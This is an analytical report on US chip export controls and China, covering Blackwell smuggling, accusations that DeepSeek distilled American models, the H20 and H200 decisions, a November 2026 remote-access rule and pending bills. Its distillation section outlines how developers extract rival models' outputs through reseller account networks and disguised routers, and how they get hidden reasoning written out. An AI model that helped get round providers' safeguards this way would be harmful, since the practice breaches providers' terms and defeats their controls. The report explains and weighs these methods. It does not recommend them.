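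Some Blackwell chips did reach China. Bloomberg reporters found loan documents in which a Chinese firm had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwells as collateral for a $14 million loan (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The rack was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had once said such systems were too big to smuggle, and a rack of this kind can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The firm that pledged the rack called its ties with Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026).

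Jensen Huang, who had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. This defends Nvidia's intentions but leaves open where the chips went. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. McGuire thought the most important question was how many chips had been diverted, and complained that Huang "could not, or would not" answer it.

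In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the consultancy SemiAnalysis wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, or about 750,000 chips at very roughly two kilowatts each. Their public evidence is customs data, in which China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Part of that gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. The prices are harder to explain innocently, since machines arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which SemiAnalysis considers far too much for anything but AI servers. The data make large-scale smuggling very likely, though the 1.5-gigawatt total also depends on private sources.

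For comparison, Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro. Even if smugglers supplied all of them, the chips would be about half of one per cent of SemiAnalysis's national total, so that total is almost no evidence of whether DeepSeek used smuggled chips.

### How distillation works through a paid interface

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. DeepSeek's accusers say that it did so with other companies' models, in breach of their terms of service. The process runs roughly as follows:

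1. The developer gets access. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so Chinese buyers go through resellers with large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.
2. A program sends the teacher thousands of questions aimed at a particular ability, such as mathematics or coding.
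3. The developer collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. OpenAI concealed o1's raw reasoning from users. A developer can get round this by giving a model a finished answer and asking it to write out the steps that might have led there.
4. The developer throws out wrong or repetitive answers.
5. The student trains on the rest, adjusting its parameters to make the teacher's words more probable.

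In the last step, training reduces this quantity, added up over every token of every answer:

loss = −log *p*(teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1.

Training one model on another's answers does not take many examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train an Alibaba model further. Reuters reporters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, and AsiaOne carried their report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The model that supplies the answers can also grade the other model's attempts, and the grades then serve as rewards in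 the kind of training that produced R1.

This kind of copying is hard to prove from outside. A single question looks like any other customer's, and a pattern appears only when tens of thousands of similar questions arrive from coordinated accounts. Only the company that runs the teacher model can see that pattern, and even its records show only what customers asked for, not what they did with the answers. The student model's style is also poor evidence, because the web contains a lot of text from ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages can pick up its phrases by accident.

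### The evidence that DeepSeek copied

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of copying American models. On 29 January 2025 Kitchen wrote that evidence "suggests" DeepSeek may have trained on o1's outputs. He added "if true" but didn't say what the evidence was. By April, Duesterberg was using a similar allegation in his *Wall Street Journal* article *Is Chinese AI All It's Cracked up to Be?* to argue that China's AI challenge had "a shoddy foundation". The allegation about illicit data presumably came from OpenAI, and he added that DeepSeek had allegedly also relied on expertise from Microsoft and other American companies. His argument holds only if the allegation is true and explains much of R1's ability, and neither was established at the time.

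The House committee's April 2025 report called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The report relied on information from American AI companies, which compete with DeepSeek but are also the only ones with the records. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that R1's phrasing resembled its own models' phrasing. The word "unlawful" is questionable because the rule the committee quoted comes from OpenAI's terms of use, and breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime.

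DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. The company said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included those answers on purpose.

R1-Zero learned to reason without examples to imitate, so R1's main ability did not have to come from o1. But DeepSeek's denial is narrower than OpenAI's accusation, because a company can use a rival's model to grade answers and clean data without copying any reasoning. Some improper use is therefore plausible, but it is unproven that R1 is essentially a copy of o1. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, nevertheless told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 by a "distillation attack". He cited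 DeepSeek's own description of using external data, but external data need not come from an American model.

The evidence about DeepSeek's conduct after R1 is stronger. OpenAI told the committee in February 2026 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised third-party routers to get around its restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The News reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond. Eleven days later, Anthropic reported more than 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude. The company said it had traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, who had used Claude to write out reasoning, grade answers and produce "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions.

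| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total, or roughly 150,000 exchanges. Even at a generous 2,000 tokens each, those exchanges would contain 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of what V3 trained on. That is too little to supply a model's general knowledge, but it could improve particular skills, since 150,000 exchanges is 30 times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers used.

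In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models, as AFP reported in *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's article in the state-run *Global Times*, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

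### What each accusation would mean for the controls

If smugglers supplied DeepSeek's chips, the rules covered the right goods but officials failed to enforce them, and the remedy would be more policing, as Kitchen proposed. If DeepSeek rented its Blackwells, it committed no offence and the rules were too narrow. Renting matters a good deal to some Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

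Chip controls do not prevent distillation, because a company that cannot buy the chips can still buy answers from a model that runs on them. In FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), Burnham described distillation as a way to circumvent the controls. He also wrote that OpenAI's allegation contradicted DeepSeek's low reported costs. That doesn't follow, because copying would help explain how DeepSeek kept its costs down, and the $5.6 million would still be the price of the training run.

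Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them because large-scale copying requires advanced chips. This seems about half right. Collecting 150,000 answers takes little more than accounts and an internet connection, but a developer who uses tasks and grades from the copied model for reinforcement learning still needs a lot of compute. Stopping the copying is mostly up to the American companies, which can check who their customers are and watch for suspicious patterns of use.

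Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data, according to AsiaOne. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without outputs from American models, but only the Chinese developers could do that.

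## The calls to restrict the H20 and what the government did

Nvidia sold the H20 legally to Chinese companies, so after R1 it was the obvious chip for Washington to restrict next.

### Why the H20 became the target

IFP estimated in spring 2025 that China already had about a million H20s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered roughly 1.3 million more for over $16 billion, or about $12,000 a chip. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's share at 30,000, which would be about 3% of the million already in China, so a ban would mostly affect the rest of the country's AI industry.

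IFP said the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which reasoning models had made more important. Even R1's training consisted largely of inference, because the model had to generate many attempts at each problem before it could be rewarded for the good ones. Developers also use inference to generate synthetic training data. IFP suggested adding a threshold for memory bandwidth, the H20's strength, to the rules, or restricting any data-centre chip packaged with memory that BIS already controlled when sold alone.

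IFP also thought the pending sales were probably illegal already. An existing rule forbids exports of such chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer" above a certain size. To stay under the limit, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 chips in each. This evidence is circumstantial but fairly persuasive, because AI companies gain a great deal from putting their chips together. By the same reasoning, IFP thought the cluster DeepSeek used for V3 had probably broken the rule, even though its chips had been legal to buy.

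### The calls of early 2025

The clearest early demand came from Congress. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz. They asked him to consider controls on the H20 and similar chips as part of the export control review Trump had ordered on 20 January. They also wanted strict licensing for Singapore unless it stopped chips passing through to China. The committee published the text on 30 January in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

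The two congressmen wrote that DeepSeek's new model had made "extensive use" of the H20. DeepSeek says it trained R1 on H800s, though it may well have used H20s to run the model for the public. The congressmen made a better point when they said they did not want Washington to be as slow to close the next loophole as it had been with the H800.

The think tank pieces published that week focused on other measures. FDD asked the administration to finalise the AI Diffusion Rule and Congress to regulate American investment in Chinese technology. Kitchen wanted better enforcement. Neither named the H20, nor did FDD in a long submission to BIS that May, a month after the government had banned the chip. In print, at least, Congress and IFP seem to have led the campaign against the H20. By August 2025, Pottinger was demanding an end to H20 sales, and Smith and Burack of Heritage argued against them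 in October.

### Three views of the AI Diffusion Rule

In early 2025 the conservative analysts wrote more about the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, than about any one chip, and they disagreed about the rule.

FDD supported the rule and wanted to strengthen it. Its May submission, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), proposed that BIS give priority to countries that screen foreign investment, match American export controls and protect university research. Allies that met these conditions would get chips more easily, and countries likely to pass chips to China would face tighter limits.

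Turkel, writing for Hudson in about March 2025, wanted stricter enforcement but opposed caps on chip sales to friendly countries. He proposed rewards for whistleblowers, checks on chips after delivery, and criminal liability and permanent trade bans for American firms that helped buyers evade the rules. He objected that only 18 countries had unrestricted access, while well over 100, including some NATO members, did not. He feared that countries unable to buy American chips would turn to Huawei, and that American chipmakers would lose sales that pay for research.

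His worry about Huawei seems inconsistent with his description of its chips as a poor substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei could also barely supply China, let alone 100 other countries. The worry is more reasonable for the 2030s, when Huawei may have more and better chips to sell.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In *Trump Must Protect American AI From China*, Smith and Burack (2025) accepted that Biden's version needed "substantial reworking" but said the administration must urgently replace it. They were particularly concerned about the Gulf, where Trump had just announced chip sales worth tens of billions of dollars and where the Emirati technology company G42 had deep ties to Huawei.

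Smith and Burack were right about the urgency. Feith told senators in June 2026 that Biden officials had made an older restriction, on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, part of the Diffusion Rule. When the administration stopped enforcing the rule, that restriction apparently lapsed too. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could then buy servers full of Blackwell chips, which the company still could not buy at home. BIS did not state publicly that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026, and a formal replacement did not come until that November.

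### The ban, the reversal and the 15% deal

In April 2025 the government stopped H20 exports, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers, much the same reason IFP had given. It imposed the ban by notifying Nvidia rather than publishing a new rule, which made the ban easy to undo.

Jensen Huang went to Mar-a-Lago and then to the White House to argue against restricting the H20, and in July Trump agreed to let the sales resume. The Commerce Department was slow to issue the licences. In August Trump agreed to speed them up in return for 15% of the revenue, and the chipmaker AMD accepted the same terms. The government's share of the $16 billion of orders that IFP had counted would have been $2.4 billion.

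Pottinger attacked the decision that month in an article with Liz Tobin, who was China director on the National Security Council (NSC) staff from 2019 to 2021, while he was deputy national security adviser. By then both worked at Garnaut Global, a firm that researches China for clients. They urged Trump to halt all H20 sales immediately, according to The Washington Times (2025), and complained that the deal "effectively monetizes what was supposed to be a national security restriction." Their complaint seems fair, because a payment to the Treasury doesn't change what the chips can do in China. Any danger that justified restricting them in April still existed in August.

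Within about five months, the US government banned the H20 and then allowed it again, and the Chinese government then told its own companies not to buy it.

### The H200

In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip related to the H100. Feith described it as "far beyond anything China can produce at scale." The Commerce Department attached fairly restrictive conditions, and by April 2026 China had not received any H200s. Feith thought Chinese resistance might be as much the reason as American discipline, since some officials in Beijing wanted Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips.

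Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

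Beijing relented a little that month, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

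The H200 decision has therefore added very little to China's computing power so far. Its opponents objected to what it might lead to, and its supporters can't point to much benefit either.

### The case for selling, and the replies

Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued for selling the H20 to China. The argument was that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software would stay dependent on an American company, which would give Washington some leverage. The sales would also pay for American research and take business from Huawei, leaving it with less money and fewer customers to help it improve. Sacks still wanted to keep some chips from China, and he wanted aggressive action against smuggling.

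The claim about research money is the weakest. IFP argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so producing H20s used factory capacity that could have supplied American buyers. Smith and Burack repeated the point in the Washington Examiner's *Supercharging China's AI capabilities would be a mistake* (2025), quoting Huang's remark that "everything is sold out." Nvidia later tried to take the remark back, but IFP's argument holds, though only as long as the shortage lasts. It never applied to H20s that Nvidia had already made and could not easily sell elsewhere.

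Smith and Burack answered that Beijing would never allow China to become dependent on American chips. China had spent over $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, and Xi Jinping had ordered officials to build a supply chain that foreigners could not cut off. Beijing's order against buying H20s strongly supports their argument, because it rejected the product that was supposed to create the dependence. But the order also weakens their picture of a China desperate for American chips, since the Chinese state often did not want the chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy. A US ban on a chip that Beijing is already blocking denies China less than it appears to.

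Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, made the same case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that January. He quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association as saying that the purpose of importing technology "is to catch up better." Pottinger treated the association as an authority on official policy because its charter commits it to Xi Jinping Thought, but it also represents Nvidia's Chinese competitors, who would probably say this whatever the policy was. His better evidence was that Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion more for chips the month before, which suggests it does not intend to rely on Nvidia.

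Pottinger also compared selling H200s to selling China the propulsion systems of American nuclear submarines. He assumed, without showing, that the chips are likewise military goods. A submarine engine has only a military use, whereas Alibaba would mostly use H200s to run a business. Pottinger was also not a neutral judge of the controls. He credited Trump with starting them in his first term, when Pottinger worked in the White House.

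None of this fully answers the point about Huawei. Even if Beijing intends to replace Nvidia, it may find that difficult while engineers at ByteDance and Tencent can buy better chips than Huawei's. A new chip improves partly because large customers use it, find its faults and write software for it. If they have Nvidia chips, they have less reason to do that work for Huawei. By August 2026, according to James, Chinese chips had cornered the domestic market. Supporters of sales had warned of this, although Beijing's own order against the H20 must be part of the reason.

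Smith and Burack replied that no Chinese company could yet match Nvidia in quality or volume. They cited a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, though other estimates came closer to a million. DeepSeek had also delayed a model after persistent trouble training it on Chinese chips. These are good reasons to think that a ban hurts China now, but they are less useful for predicting how quickly Huawei would improve with the whole Chinese market to itself.

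Feith addressed that question in June 2026. He pointed out that China had come to dominate or master solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones without comparable American export controls. These examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off, but not that cutting it off has no effect on how fast it does so. His reply on market share was stronger. He argued that selling more chips to China could cause American companies to lose business in other countries, because Chinese firms would use the chips to train better models and build cloud services that compete with American ones there. Feith is not a detached observer, since the April ban he praised came from an administration whose NSC staff he had served on in early 2025.

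A model by the research firm Rhodium Group puts rough numbers on the disagreement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two policies. In the first, Chinese companies rent American computing power through American cloud providers. In the second, Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. These are its estimates of the American lead in computing power in 2030:

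| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent computing power to China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If supporters of sales are completely right about the effect on Huawei, and renting keeps Chinese production slow while strict controls make it fast, the American lead is fivefold under either policy. If they are only partly right, strict controls produce a larger lead. But the estimates stop in 2030, and the argument about dependence is a long-term one. The estimates also leave out revenue and whatever leverage Washington would get from being able to cut China off, which is greater with rented computing power than with chips already delivered.

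### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC, although BIS normally writes export controls itself. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia over his ties to the Megaspeed executive Alice Huang. He was back as chief executive by early December.

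Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the rule works. Anyone exporting or transferring controlled chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Similar limits cover Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance:

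total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using for V3 would total about 32 million units, nearly three times the threshold. An operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

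The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

The early effects look large. Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

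### Bills before Congress in December 2026

An administration can withdraw a rule as easily as it issued one, as the H20 ban showed. Supporters of the controls therefore want Congress to write them into law. Three bills are close to joining the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their contents:

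- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address remote access. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

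The ban in the first bill would not cover the H20 or the H200. Congress might use the 30-day review to stop H200 licences, but the sales would remain legal by default. So the bill would neither deliver the end to H20 sales that Pottinger asked for in August 2025 nor fully reverse the H200 decision he opposed in January 2026.

The bills have moved steadily through Congress. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected that the three measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).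 Faisal reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. The House has separately passed a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

The three bills were still not law in early December and could still be defeated late, as a similar measure was in 2025. Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove that measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. Banks told Huang at the 3 December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his earlier bill and was now claiming to support the new one.
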